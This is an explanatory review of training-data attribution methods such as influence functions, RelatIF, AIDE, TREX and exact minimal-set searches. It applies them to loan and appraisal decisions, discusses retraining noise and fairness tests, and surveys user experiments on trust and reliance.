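A loan officer who reviews twenty applications in a day might see the same unusual past default beside several of them. Barshan and colleagues expect this repetition to damage users' confidence in the model, though they did not test this with users.

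### Relative influence

RelatIF, the method that Barshan and colleagues propose, divides each case's influence on one prediction by a measure of its effect on the whole model. It comes in two versions:

θ-relative influence = I_i / ‖H⁻¹g_i‖

ℓ-relative influence = I_i / √I_ii

I_i is the influence of training case i on the new case's loss, and g_i is the gradient of the training case's own loss. The first version divides I_i by the length of H⁻¹g_i, which measures how far the case shifts the parameters overall. The second divides I_i by the square root of I_ii, the case's influence on its own loss, which limits how much the case changes predictions in general.

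Both versions cancel the error in the example of A and B. B's error is 19 times as large as A's, so B's influence on the new applicant is also 19 times as large. But so is the number that RelatIF divides it by, and the two past applicants get scores of equal size and opposite sign. In logistic regression, relative influence therefore does not depend on how surprising a past outcome was.

The new lists look much more sensible. In the digit test, the 50,000 places now held about 30,000 different images, and the model gave these images, on average, a 92% or 93% chance of being the digit on their label. For Vasyukov, the list became Gasyukov, Tsayukov, Tzarakov and similar names. Only 26% to 35% of the method's top digit images were among the nearest matches by pixel values, so it does more than find lookalikes.

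Relative influence doesn't rank past loans by their effect on the decision. If the officer wants to know whether one doubtful past loan could have caused an application to be declined, the ordinary influence score is the relevant estimate. The difference may be small in practice. Barshan and colleagues removed the top-ranked training case for each of 100 digit predictions and retrained the model. The model's loss on the predicted digit rose by an average of 0.0106 when they chose the case by ordinary influence and by about 0.0085 when they used relative influence, a gap no larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The model's parameters shifted about ten times less with relative influence.

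More seriously, relative influence can hide unusual cases that the reader needs to see. Nematov and colleagues tested this by planting labelling rules in a collection of text messages. For one rule, they added 110 messages in French and labelled 88 as spam and 22 as ordinary. A good explanation for a new French message should show some of the 22 exceptions among the opposing cases. Across three such rules, exceptions made up 74% to 91% of the opposing cases found by ordinary influence, but 10% to 25% of those found by RelatIF.

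A bank could have the same problem if it usually recorded missed payments during an agreed payment holiday as defaults but occasionally recorded them correctly. The model would make large errors on the few correct records because they differ from the usual pattern. Those records would also be the best evidence that a decline was based on bad bookkeeping, but relative influence could leave them off the list.

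### Contrasting and varied cases

AIDE, the method that Nematov and colleagues propose, keeps surprising cases if they resemble the new one. It also divides the influential cases into four lists, according to their outcome and the direction of their effect. For an applicant whom the model expects to default, the lists could look like this:

| AIDE's name for the list | Past outcome | Effect on the predicted chance of default | Possible case |
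|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Defaulted | Raised it | High debts, like the new applicant's |
| Support by contrast | Repaid | Raised it | Low debts |
| Oppose | Repaid | Lowered it | High debts, like the new applicant's |
| Oppose by contrast | Defaulted | Lowered it | Low debts |

The second row may seem odd because a repaid loan counts towards a decline. When a person with low debts repays, that record strengthens the model's link between low debts and repayment, and so between high debts and default. In this case, the part of the logistic formula that compares the two files is negative. Officers would probably need this explained before they could use the list.

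AIDE first discards cases with ordinary influence scores. It keeps a case with a positive score only if the score is above the upper quartile by more than three times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores), and it applies a matching rule to negative scores. It then builds a short list from the remaining cases in each group, favoring cases that are influential, similar to the new case, and different from one another, so that five nearly identical defaulters don't fill the list.

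The lists now rank past applicants by resemblance as well as influence. Nematov and colleagues settled by trial and error on weights of 0.8 for resemblance and 0.2 for influence. A bank would have to choose its own weights, and its choice could change which past applicants are shown. It would also need a sensible measure of resemblance for loan files, which the tests on messages and photographs did not provide.

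AIDE also chooses which lists to show based on whether the user considers the prediction correct, ambiguous or wrong. It shows only the two supporting lists for a correct prediction, "support" and "oppose" for an ambiguous one, and all four lists for a wrong one. This suits a developer who knows the answer. But a loan officer who finds a decline plausible and selects "correct" would see only cases that favour the decline, just when opposing cases might be most useful. A bank could avoid this by always showing both supporting and opposing cases.

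Nematov and colleagues asked 33 unpaid volunteers, including professors, researchers and students, to rate AIDE's explanations of image classifications. Among the 16 people with expert or advanced knowledge of machine learning, 88% said the explanation helped them understand a correct prediction, and 88% said it helped them understand a wrong one. Among the other 17, 87% said it helped with the correct prediction and 67% with the wrong one. Everyone agreed that the contrast between groups of images improved their understanding.

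These ratings show that people liked the format, but none came from people deciding on loans. The study did not check whether participants understood the model or made better decisions. Nematov and colleagues also did not show participants other methods for comparison, because they worried that participants would guess which one the researchers preferred.

### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

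The influence function needs slopes, which decision trees lack because their predictions jump at each split. LeafInfluence, a method for boosted trees, holds the splits fixed and estimates how changing one training case's weight would change the leaf values. *TREX* (Brophy and Lowd, 2020) instead trains a second, simpler model to imitate the boosted trees. The second model treats two applicants as similar if they reach the same leaves, and its predictions are weighted sums over the training cases.

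TREX explains an imitation of the model, and the imitation may differ from the original. Geertsema and Lu checked TREX on price models, where the exact weights are available. They found an average correlation of 0.67 between TREX's scores and the true effects of changing past prices.

A second problem, which could mislead an officer more directly, is that TREX fits the imitation to the boosted model's predictions for past applicants. Their real outcomes affect the imitation only through the boosted model. With the similarity measure that Brophy and Lowd used in their tests, TREX counts a past applicant in favour of approval if the model rated them a good risk, even if they then defaulted. A screen that showed the real outcome beside the score would present that default as a reason to lend.

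Tabular foundation models raise a different difficulty. These are neural networks trained in advance on many tables, often artificial ones. A bank gives the model the records and outcomes of past applicants, along with the new applicant's record, and gets a prediction for the new applicant in a single pass through the network. *Closing the Context Gap* (2026) reports that such models often match or beat boosted trees, and *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN* (2026) lists financial risk management among their high-stakes uses.

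The bank's past applicants never change the network's parameters, so the influence function has no parameter shift to estimate. But the bank can measure a past applicant's exact leave-one-out effect without retraining, by removing that applicant from the table and running the prediction again. Doing this for 4,000 past applicants still takes 4,000 extra runs.

Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, estimate these effects in a few seconds, at least a hundred times faster than deletion. They fit a simple linear model that predicts outcomes from the network's internal description of each case, then apply the influence formula to that model. Across 38 data sets, their scores for each past case's effect on its own prediction had an average rank correlation with the true deletion effects of 0.67 on one network and 0.79 on the other. A loan officer's list requires scores for effects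 on new cases, and these had a correlation of only 0.33 on the one network where the team reported them. Actual deletion is therefore the better choice for a bank that can wait for it.

Tabular foundation models don't bring back exact weights for past cases either. Nguyen, Chesneau and Bhan (2026), in *The Standardization Trap*, tested five public models and found that changing one past outcome altered the weight of others in all of them. In their house-sales example, a model may give little weight to one unusually high price, but more when nearby homes also sold for high prices. The software rescales past outcomes before passing them to the network, which can make fixed weights look variable, so the team designed its tests to rule this out.

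Fixed weights still reproduced a median of 72% of the variation in the models' predictions when the team redrew the past outcomes from the same underlying pattern. The weights could serve as a rough summary if they are labeled as approximate on the screen. The tests used numerical outcomes and only 256 past cases at a time, so the figure for loan approvals could be quite different.

### Applicants whom the bank declined

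All the methods in this section for estimating influence require past outcomes, and declined applicants have none. The bank never lent them money, so it can't know whether they would have repaid. A model that learns from repayment records has no loss to calculate for these people, so its influence list for a new decline includes only past applicants the bank approved.

Suppose 100 people with files like the new applicant's have applied over the years. The bank declined 90 and lent to ten, six of whom defaulted. A list could include five of those defaulters, which would look like strong evidence, but it would contain no information about the 90 who were declined. Earlier officers may also have approved the ten for reasons missing from their files, such as a guarantor or a long relationship with the bank. The 90 could then be worse risks than the ten, or better ones if the officers' judgement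 was poor.

A gap in the training data is hard to notice from a list of influential cases. In Koh and Liang's readmission test, the 20 missing children could not appear on the list, and the researchers knew the children were missing only because they had removed them. A loan officer would see only the cases that were left. Each applicant the bank declines is another person with no repayment outcome, so the gap doesn't close as the bank collects more data.

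A bank can give declined applicants an estimated outcome and include them in training. They can then appear on the list of influential cases, but a "default" beside their names is a guess and should be labeled as one. A bank can also train the model to predict its officers' past decisions instead of repayment, which gives declined applicants a real outcome, the decision itself. A list of similar declined applicants would then show that the new decision is consistent with earlier ones, even if the earlier ones were all wrong. With an ordinary repayment model, the bank could at least show the number of similar applicants it declined beside the list. In the example, the officer would see that the bank lent to ten similar applicants, five of whom defaulted, and declined 90 others.

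## Computer tests of whether the listed cases matter and whether the list is stable

Before any loan officer or appraiser reads an influence list, a developer can check it by changing the training data, retraining the model and seeing how much the prediction changes. Changing the recorded price of a top-ranked sale, or deleting the sale, should move the estimate more than doing the same to a sale near the bottom of the ranking. These checks measure faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model does.

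### Changing a past outcome

In a perturbation test, the developer changes one training case's outcome and compares the change in a prediction with the change that the case's score implies. Geertsema and Lu ran this test in 2026 on 20 public data sets of 252 to 10,000 records, all with numerical outcomes. For each data set, they trained a boosted-tree model and picked 30 training cases at random. They raised each case's outcome by one standard deviation, a typical distance from the average, and recalculated up to 50 predictions while keeping the trees' splits fixed.

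They then correlated the actual changes with the scores from three methods: their own exact instance weights, called AXIL; TREX, which approximates the boosted trees with a simpler model; and BoostIn, which adapts TracIn to boosted trees. A correlation of 1 means that the scores track the changes perfectly. The correlation averaged about 0.28 for BoostIn, with a range of 0.02 to 0.69, and 0.67 for TREX, with a range of 0.13 to 0.98.

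AXIL scored 1.000 on every data set, but only because the test defines the right answer as the AXIL weight multiplied by the change in the outcome. BoostIn's low score is less damning because the method, like TracIn, measures a case's contribution during training and was not designed to forecast the effect of correcting a price. Still, an appraiser who used BoostIn scores to judge how much a wrongly recorded price mattered would be badly misled.

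### Removing the top-ranked cases

A removal test is harder to pass, because the model can form new splits when it is retrained without the cases. For up to 100 predictions in each data set, Geertsema and Lu ranked the training cases by the absolute value of their scores. They removed the top 0.1%, retrained the model, and recorded how much the prediction changed. They repeated this with the top 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and 2%, and averaged the five changes. A larger average means the method found cases that mattered more.

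| Method | Average correlation in the perturbation test | Data sets where it was best or tied under removal | Data sets where it was the only best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXIL | 1.000 | 18 of 20 | 5 |
| BoostIn | 0.28 | 11 of 20 | 2 |
| TREX | 0.67 | 9 of 20 | 0 |
| LeafInfluence | Not included | 1 of 14 | 0 |

A tie here means a statistical test found no significant difference from the best method. LeafInfluence was too slow to run on the six largest data sets.

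BoostIn did much better on this test than on the first. On concrete-strength data, its correlation in the perturbation test was only 0.04, but removing its top-ranked cases moved predictions by an average of 3.3 megapascals, compared with 3.8 for AXIL and 0.9 for randomly chosen cases. A method can therefore be good at finding cases whose removal matters but nearly useless for predicting how correcting a case's outcome would change a prediction.

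The methods usually differed less from one another than from random selection. In a data set of Boston home values, which average about $22,500, removing AXIL's top-ranked records changed an estimate by about $1,800, compared with $1,600 for BoostIn, $1,500 for TREX and $670 for random records. A firm that already uses BoostIn to find sales worth investigating would not gain much accuracy by switching to AXIL, although AXIL was the fastest of the methods.

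Geertsema and Lu adapted the removal test from earlier work, and their changes may have helped AXIL. The original version ranks cases by how much they reduce the loss on the test case, then checks whether that loss rises after removal. Their version measures how much the prediction changes, and the prediction is what AXIL explains. It also ignores whether a case raised or lowered the estimate, so one removal can take out cases of both kinds, whose effects partly cancel.

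The test also covers far more cases than a reader would see. With 8,000 training cases, the top 0.1% is eight cases and the top 2% is 160. A method could do well because it ranks the first 160 sensibly, even if it chooses the top five poorly.

### When retraining changes the list

Many training procedures involve random choices, which are determined by a number called the seed. A neural network starts from random parameters and sees the training cases in a random order, and each tree in a random forest is trained on its own random sample of the cases. The boosted trees in Geertsema and Lu's tests used every training case in every tree, so their training involved little or no randomness, but networks and forests can give a different prediction each time they are retrained.

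Suppose a loan model gives an applicant a 64% chance of default when trained with one random seed and 61% with another. If removing one past defaulter from the training data changes the figure by 0.1 percentage points, retraining once without that case can't reveal the effect, because the difference between the two runs would mostly reflect the seed. A ranking of cases based on such differences would also mostly reflect the seed.

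Researchers first tested influence functions by comparing them with retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained small networks to classify iris flowers and examined the flower that each network got most wrong. With a penalty on large parameters, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the effects of removing training cases, compared with 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. They continued training from the existing parameters after each removal, so a new random start can't explain these drops. However, the results come from one flower per network, and on other data the team found that the scores' accuracy varied considerably with the test case.

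Two years later, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) argued in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* that most of the mismatch came from three differences between the methods rather than from error. First, retraining from scratch starts from new random parameters, whereas an influence function considers small movements away from the existing ones. Second, software adds a stabilising number to the influence function's formula, which keeps the estimated model close to the original. Third, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point, so training again without a case may also fit the other cases better. For most networks, these differences contributed at least ten times as much to the mismatch as errors in the approximation itself.

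Bae and colleagues found that influence functions instead closely match the effect of removing a case while keeping the model's predictions near their current values. That effect may be reasonable to show a loan officer, who has to judge this model's decision rather than a hypothetical replacement's. But the bank shouldn't tell the officer that the model would have approved the application if it had never been trained on a particular loan.

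The effect of removing a training case can itself be too noisy to rank. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (Nguyen, Seo and Oh, 2023) showed this with small image classifiers, one trained on 150 images of three digits and another on 500 photographs. The team obtained 50 versions of each model with and without each training image, using ten random starts and five late stages of training. They then tested whether the image's effect on each prediction differed from zero. The average p-value was 0.331 for the digits and 0.692 for the photographs, both above the usual 0.05 threshold for a detectable effect.

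These averages fell to 0.025 and 0.487 when the starting parameters stayed the same and only the order of the images changed, so the random start was the larger source of noise. In rare cases, a training image had a consistent effect on a prediction across runs. The team recommended relying on influence scores only in those cases.

One scoring method in the study was much steadier than the effects it was supposed to estimate. Its average p-value on the digits was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for actual removal. A bank that retrained its model and got the same five past loans again could therefore be wrong to conclude that the list was right.

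### Building randomness into the definition

Work from 2025 and 2026 includes the randomness of training in the definition of influence. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes the retrained model's output as a range of possible values and considers how removing a case changes that range. The removal might shift the average or change how much the output varies between training runs. For example, including a past loan in the training data could leave the average predicted chance of default at 64% but make the prediction vary much more between runs.

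Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) show in *f-INE* how arbitrary an influence score from a single training run can be. They trained a digit classifier twice, changing only the order of two images of the digit 1. One image got a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later.

One proposal is to measure influence by how easily someone could tell, from the result of a training run, whether the training data included the case. The score, μ, is the difference between the typical results with and without the case, divided by the ordinary variation between runs. Its sign gives the direction of the effect. If μ is 0, the best guess is no better than chance. If μ is 1, the best guess is right about 69% of the time, and if it is 3, about 93%. A loan officer could understand this score more easily than a raw influence score, because a value near zero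 would mean that the past loan's effect is too small to distinguish from the ordinary variation between runs.

Two cases can have the same average effect on a prediction but affect it differently from run to run, so averages alone can't show which matters more. For example, removing loan A might always lower a predicted chance of default by 0.1 percentage points, while removing loan B lowers it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. Panda and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears in the limit for training made up of many similar small steps, so they can rank cases by a single number, μ. They estimate μ from one run by comparing training steps that include the case with steps that leave it out. Their method selected mostly the same cases across random seeds, but they tested it on images and text, not on loan or sales records.

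Noise also makes scoring methods look worse than they are. In another common test, researchers train models on many random subsets of the data and correlate their predictions with those that the scores imply. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give the effect of noise on this correlation as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

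where R is the number of training runs per subset and λ is the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They estimated λ at 3.43 for an image classifier. Even perfect scores would then reach a correlation of only about 0.48 with one run per subset, or 0.77 with five. For two language tasks λ was 0.19 and 0.39, so one run would be enough to reach about 0.92 and 0.85.

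Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. This reproduced the usual five-run results with two to five times fewer retrainings. Some of the poor results in older studies may therefore be due to noisy measurement. But the correction doesn't make a list of single loans reliable. The subsets in these tests differ in many cases at once, and one loan's effect would be far smaller relative to the same noise.

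Ranking groups instead of single cases may give a steadier list. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) traces the behaviour of tabular foundation models to the artificial tables they were trained on. Influence rankings of single training tasks had a stability score of 0.85 across seeds and stages of training, compared with 0.91 when the tasks were grouped by the process that generated them. The gain was smaller for some other methods. A bank might similarly get a steadier list by ranking branches or years of lending, but the study did not test this. Two stable methods can still disagree with each other because they measure different kinds of influence.

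### Two sales that each look unimportant

Grouping also helps when related cases each have little influence but together decide the outcome, like the three hundred similar defaulters described earlier. This can happen with as few as two cases, and it would still happen if training involved no randomness.

In this invented example, an appraiser's model is again a straight line relating price to floor area. It was fitted to four ordinary homes that sold for £180,000 to £220,000 and two nearly identical large houses of 300 square metres that sold for £700,000 each. The model estimates the price of a new 200-square-metre home at £449,100.

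| Sale removed | Its price | Estimate without it | Effect of including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m² home | £180,000 | £444,600 | +£4,500 |
| 90 m² home | £190,000 | £447,000 | +£2,100 |
| 110 m² home | £210,000 | £451,900 | −£2,800 |
| 120 m² home | £220,000 | £454,500 | −£5,400 |
| One 300 m² house | £700,000 | £447,300 | +£1,800 |
| Both 300 m² houses | £700,000 each | £300,000 | +£149,100 |

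The two large houses rank last by leave-one-out effect, although together they account for a third of the estimate. An appraiser who saw the top four sales would see only ordinary homes and have no reason to suspect that the estimate depends on two expensive houses, perhaps sold by the same developer on the same street.

Adding up the two separate effects of £1,800 doesn't solve this, since the total is only £3,600. An influence function is even less accurate here, putting the pair's effect at about £1,800. Estimates may be more accurate on real data than in this example. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, built 1,700 groups of training cases from each of five data sets, including the hospital-readmission records that Koh and Liang had used. Each group contained between 0.25% and 25% of the training cases. Some groups were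 made up of cases that shared a feature value or formed a cluster, and others of cases that strongly influenced the same prediction.

Koh and colleagues removed each group of training cases, retrained a logistic regression and compared the effect with the group's summed influence. The rank correlations were between 0.89 and 0.99, but the sums usually underestimated the effect. A lender could therefore use summed influence to identify which year of lending matters most to a decision, but not to estimate how far the prediction would move without that year. Koh and colleagues also constructed data on which the ranking fails, so the correlations may be lower on other data sets.

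### Searching for the most influential set

Finding the pair in the example is easy because there are only 15 possible pairs. Checking every set of ten cases out of 100 would take about 200 days at a million sets per second. A common shortcut repeatedly removes the most influential remaining case. In the example, it would remove the 120-square-metre home first and miss the better pair, because it doesn't reconsider earlier choices.

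Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, solve the search exactly for the slope of a straight-line relationship after adjusting for other factors, such as the price of an extra square metre after allowing for location. Removing a set S changes the slope by

Σ w_i / (T − Σ c_i)

where both sums run over the cases in S. Here w_i is how strongly case i pulls the slope away from where it would otherwise be, c_i is how much the case helps to hold the slope in place, and T is the total of all the c_i. The denominator is what remains to hold the line after the removal, and it explains the hidden pair. Removing one large house leaves 61% of the variation in floor area, measured in squared distances from the average. Removing both leaves 2%, so the four small homes can swing the line almost freely.

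The algorithm starts with a guess, η, at the largest possible change in the slope. It scores each case as w_i + ηc_i, takes the k highest, calculates the change that removing them would cause, and uses that as the next guess. It stops when the set no longer changes, typically after three rounds. Finding the 100,000 most influential cases among a million took less than a fifth of a second. In more than 10,000 simulations of each type of small problem, the algorithm's result always matched that of a full search, whereas picking cases one at a time sometimes missed the best set.

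Konrad and Kuschnig applied the method to seven trials of microcredit (small loans to poor households). The smallest trial had 961 observations. Removing a single observation reverses the sign of the estimated average effect in two of the trials, and removing 15 is enough in all seven. An appraiser's price per square metre could be just as sensitive to a few observations. The exact method doesn't extend to boosted trees or to a logistic loan model, so a developer would need an approximation for those.

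### The smallest set that reverses a decision

A loan officer may care more about whether an application would still be declined than about how far the probability moves. Han and Ghosh (2020), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations using Minimal Forcing Subsets*, look for the smallest set of training cases whose removal would reverse the model's decision. If removing three past loans would reverse a decline, that decline deserves a closer look than one that would stand even if 300 were removed.

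Their method fits a second model to the same data but forces it to give the opposite decision on the new applicant. The forced model fits some past loans much worse than the first model does. The method removes the loan whose fit worsens most, updates both models and repeats the process until the forced model fits about as well as the first. To save time, it normally estimates the effect of each removal instead of retraining.

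On an artificial data set of 100 points, the quick version picked 13 points to reverse one decision. Retraining after each removal reduced this to 11, at which point the decision was evenly balanced. Because the method picks cases one at a time, it could also miss a smaller set for the reason Konrad and Kuschnig describe. The count is best read as an upper limit on the size of the smallest set, and only after the developer has retrained the model without the chosen cases and confirmed that the decision changes.

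Han and Ghosh also tried the method on an applicant from the home-equity credit file who had good credit performance but whom the model had rated bad with 99% confidence. Their method picked mainly nearby past applicants with bad outcomes, which suggests how the mistake arose. The supporting cases picked by an influence function were also nearby but all had good outcomes, so they did little to explain the mistake. This was a single applicant, chosen for illustration. Han and Ghosh also left open whether the set of cases their method picks is unique. If two different sets of loans would each reverse a decision, an officer shown only one of them would get a false impression of where the decision comes from.

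### Changing past outcomes to test for bias

A bank that suspects its records are biased can change some of the recorded outcomes instead of deleting the records, then retrain the model and see whether an applicant gets a different decision. Kim, Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation*, automate the search for such changes for neural networks. They limit it to records that could plausibly be biased, such as those of past applicants from the same protected group who received the same outcome.

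The method averages two rankings to choose which outcomes to change first. One uses the instance weights from a linear regression fitted to the same data. The other compares which of the network's internal units switch on for the new applicant and for each past one. The tests covered more than 1,100 people from seven data sets often used in fairness research.

In a German credit data set, an exhaustive search showed that changing a single past outcome would reverse the decision for 38 of 182 test applicants, or 21%. The method found such an outcome for all 38 after trying at most about a tenth of the eligible records for each person. With the same number of attempts, choosing records at random worked for 17 applicants, and choosing the most similar records worked for 15. In four larger data sets, the method found reversals for 9% to 22% of the people tested by changing at most 0.1% of the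 outcomes. The true shares may be higher, because the method couldn't search every combination.

The team left out influence functions, an obvious comparison, because they were too slow. On a data set of students, the four versions it tried took between about one hour and 70 hours per person.

It is alarming that one record among hundreds can reverse a fifth of the decisions. A reversal shows that the decision depends on that record, which gives the bank a reason to check it, but doesn't show that the record is wrong. Kim and colleagues say that choosing which records to suspect requires expertise from outside computer science. The test makes more sense if the model learned from officers' past approvals, because changing a refusal to an approval describes something that a fairer officer might have done. If the model learned from repayment records, changing a repaid loan to a default invents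 an event that didn't happen.

Because training is partly random, a borderline applicant's decision might flip after retraining even if no record had changed. The bank should repeat the comparison with several random seeds before attributing a changed decision to a particular loan.

### Testing the list on the screen

Most of these tests measure a method's average performance over many predictions. A bank could also test the list it shows an officer by removing the five listed loans together and retraining the model a few times with different seeds. The screen could then show that without these loans, the applicant's predicted chance of default would be between 60% and 63% instead of 64%. If the bank declines anyone above 50%, the officer would know that the decline doesn't depend on those five loans.

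Retraining the model cannot show whether the officer will make a better decision after reading the list. Influential cases can be unhelpful to a reader, like the misclassified surnames in Barshan and colleagues' test. Konrad and Kuschnig note that a highly influential set of cases may reflect bad records, a poorly chosen model, an unusual subgroup or a real pattern, and that telling these apart takes knowledge of the field. An experienced appraiser might recognise the two large houses as sales from an unrepresentative development, while a novice might take them as proof that the estimate is sound. Finding out which happens more often requires experiments with people.

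## Experiments on trust, reliance and fairness judgments

Few experiments have shown people training cases ranked by their influence on the model's decision. Most of the evidence on reliance and fairness comes from explanations that show similar cases, which would include a nearly identical case that an influence list leaves out. Those results may therefore not apply to influence lists.

### Influence lists for failing water pipes

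In *Physiological Indicators for User Trust in Machine Learning with Influence Enhanced Fact-Checking*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2019) asked 22 people, mainly researchers and students, to act as a water company's asset manager. In each task, participants read that a model predicted a pipe would fail the next year and that the model was either 90% or 55% accurate. They then decided whether to replace the pipe and rated their trust in the prediction from 1 to 9. The accuracy figures came from two neural networks that the team had built from records of 9,062 pipes in one part of a city.

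Before deciding, participants saw a chart of past pipes from the training data. The team had used an influence function to rank these pipes by their influence on the model's prediction. The chart showed the ten highest-ranked pipes, the ten lowest-ranked, both groups or, for comparison, none. Each pipe was drawn as a line crossing five scales: diameter, length, age, number of past failures, and whether it failed in the year being checked. The new pipe's line was red, and thicker lines meant higher influence scores. Each participant completed all eight combinations of chart and accuracy twice.

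With the 90% model, participants trusted the prediction more when they saw the top ten pipes than when they saw the bottom ten or none. They also trusted it more when they saw both groups than when they saw none. With the 55% model, the team found no significant differences between the charts. Participants trusted the 90% model more than the 55% model whichever chart they saw. The team set its significance threshold for four comparisons, although four conditions make six pairs. The three differences between charts also pass the stricter threshold for six comparisons.

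*Effects of Influence on User Trust in Predictive Decision Making* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports the same finding in almost the same words. All five people who wrote the first publication also co-wrote this one, so it is probably a shorter account of the same experiment and not a replication.

The lists did not noticeably raise trust in the weak model, which is encouraging, but participants had just read that this model was right only 55% of the time, so they already had reason to be wary of it. A loan officer has a harder job, because a model that is 90% accurate is still wrong about one applicant in ten, and the officer doesn't know which. Zhou and colleagues report how much participants trusted the predictions, but not whether they made the right decisions about the pipes. The model also predicted failure for every pipe, so the experiment did not test trust in a prediction that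 a pipe will hold.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the extra trust to similarity. They describe the top ten as the training pipes most similar to the new one and the bottom ten as the least similar, and they suggest that people could justify a decision by pointing to similar pipes. But the most influential cases can differ from the most similar ones, and the experiment had no list chosen by similarity alone, so any ten similar pipes might have raised trust as much. If most of the top ten had failed and most of the bottom ten had not, participants might also have just counted the failures.

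The bottom ten pipes may also have been important. Influence scores can be positive or negative, and the team describes sorting them from highest to lowest without mentioning absolute values. If three pipes have scores of +5, 0 and −5, the pipe with −5 ranks last, although it affects the prediction as strongly as the first, in the opposite direction. The bottom ten could therefore have been the strongest opposing cases, drawn with the thinnest lines. If so, participants had good reason to trust the prediction less after seeing them than after seeing the top ten. The published formula also leaves out a constant whose sign determines which end of the ranking holds the supporting pipes.

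The team also measured skin conductance and finger blood flow, hoping to detect trust without asking about it. These signals only partly matched the ratings. Trust ratings rose when participants saw only the top ten pipes, but the blood-flow measures changed noticeably only when participants saw both groups.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

Trust is an attitude towards a model, while reliance is what a person does with its output. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, review 22 experiments and argue that trust ratings don't reveal whether people rely on a model appropriately. A yes-or-no decision has four possible results:

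| Model's advice | Person follows it | Person overrules it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applicants. Without a list of influential training cases, a loan officer follows 70 of the 80 right recommendations and 8 of the 20 wrong ones, and so makes 82 correct decisions. With a list that raises trust, the officer follows 78 of the right recommendations and 16 of the wrong ones, and again makes 82 correct decisions. The officer agrees with the model 94 times instead of 78 and may report much more trust, but is no more accurate and accepts twice as many of the model's mistakes.

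People can also agree with correct advice simply because they would have made the same decision without it. In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review, participants therefore make a decision both before and after seeing the advice. Researchers can then measure how often people who were initially wrong switched to correct advice, and how often people who were initially right resisted wrong advice.

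People who trust a model more may be worse at rejecting its wrong advice. In an experiment reported in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), an assistant explained a model's advice in conversation. Participants who trusted the model more agreed with it more and switched to its advice more often, but they were less likely to keep a correct decision when the advice was wrong. This correlation doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, but it means that the higher ratings in the pipe experiment could reflect either better or worse use of the model.

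### Influence rankings for a flawed model

A second experiment with true influence rankings tested whether people would notice that a model was unreliable. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to depend on a meaningless marker, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the marker to other images changed its prediction for more than 85% of them to the class linked to the marker. Such a model can look accurate as long as the marker and the class appear together.

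In one experiment, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, judged classifiers of dog breeds. They saw influential training images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, scores for named concepts, or just the predictions. They then rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from "definitely not" to "definitely". The researchers warned only one of the two groups about possible markers.

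Influential training images helped neither the warned nor the unwarned group detect the flawed models. Only the concept scores helped, and only in the warned group when the marker was visible.

Influence scores did identify the four training children in Koh and Liang's hospital test, but Koh and Liang had created that fault themselves and chose a misjudged child to examine. Adebayo and colleagues advise people who suspect a particular marker to compute the ranking for an input that contains it. If a loan model relied on a code that one branch adds to its files, an officer at another branch could read many influence lists without seeing an applicant who has the code.

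### Two similar cases beside each prediction

An experiment with similar cases provides better evidence that past cases can improve decisions. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) mentions influence functions as one way to choose examples, but its experiment used the two nearest neighbours, the training cases whose recorded facts are closest to the new case's. Half of the 26 participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, based on facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

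Participants first made 16 decisions alone. They then saw the same cases in a new order with a model's predictions, and talked through their reasoning as they decided. For eight cases, the screen also showed feature weights from LIME. For the other eight, it showed two similar people, with the model's prediction and the true answer for each. The team chose cases so that the model was wrong on six of the 16, which is more often than usual.

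| Task | Participants alone | With the prediction and feature weights | With the prediction and two similar cases | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% | 62.5% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% | 62.5% |

When shown similar cases, participants were about nine percentage points more accurate than the model and ten or eleven points more accurate than they had been alone. The improvement over working alone was statistically significant for professions (p = 0.04) but not quite for income (p = 0.07). Participants could not have reached this accuracy just by copying the true answers of the two similar people, which would have given only 63% accuracy on the income task and 60% on the profession task.

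The similar cases mainly helped participants resist the model's mistakes. Across both tasks, when participants were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept the right answer 24 times out of 38 with similar cases, compared with 13 out of 31 with feature weights. Participants shown similar cases were somewhat less willing to accept good advice than those shown feature weights. When participants were initially wrong and the model was right, they switched to the right answer 26 times out of 42 with similar cases and 25 out of 35 with feature weights.

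Participants often looked at whether the model had been right about the two similar people. The counts that Chen and colleagues report show how much this mattered when the model was wrong about the new person:

| Model's predictions for the two similar people | Participants' correct decisions when the model was wrong |
|---|---|
| Both wrong | 20 of 23 |
| One wrong | 5 of 22 |
| Both right | 9 of 33 |

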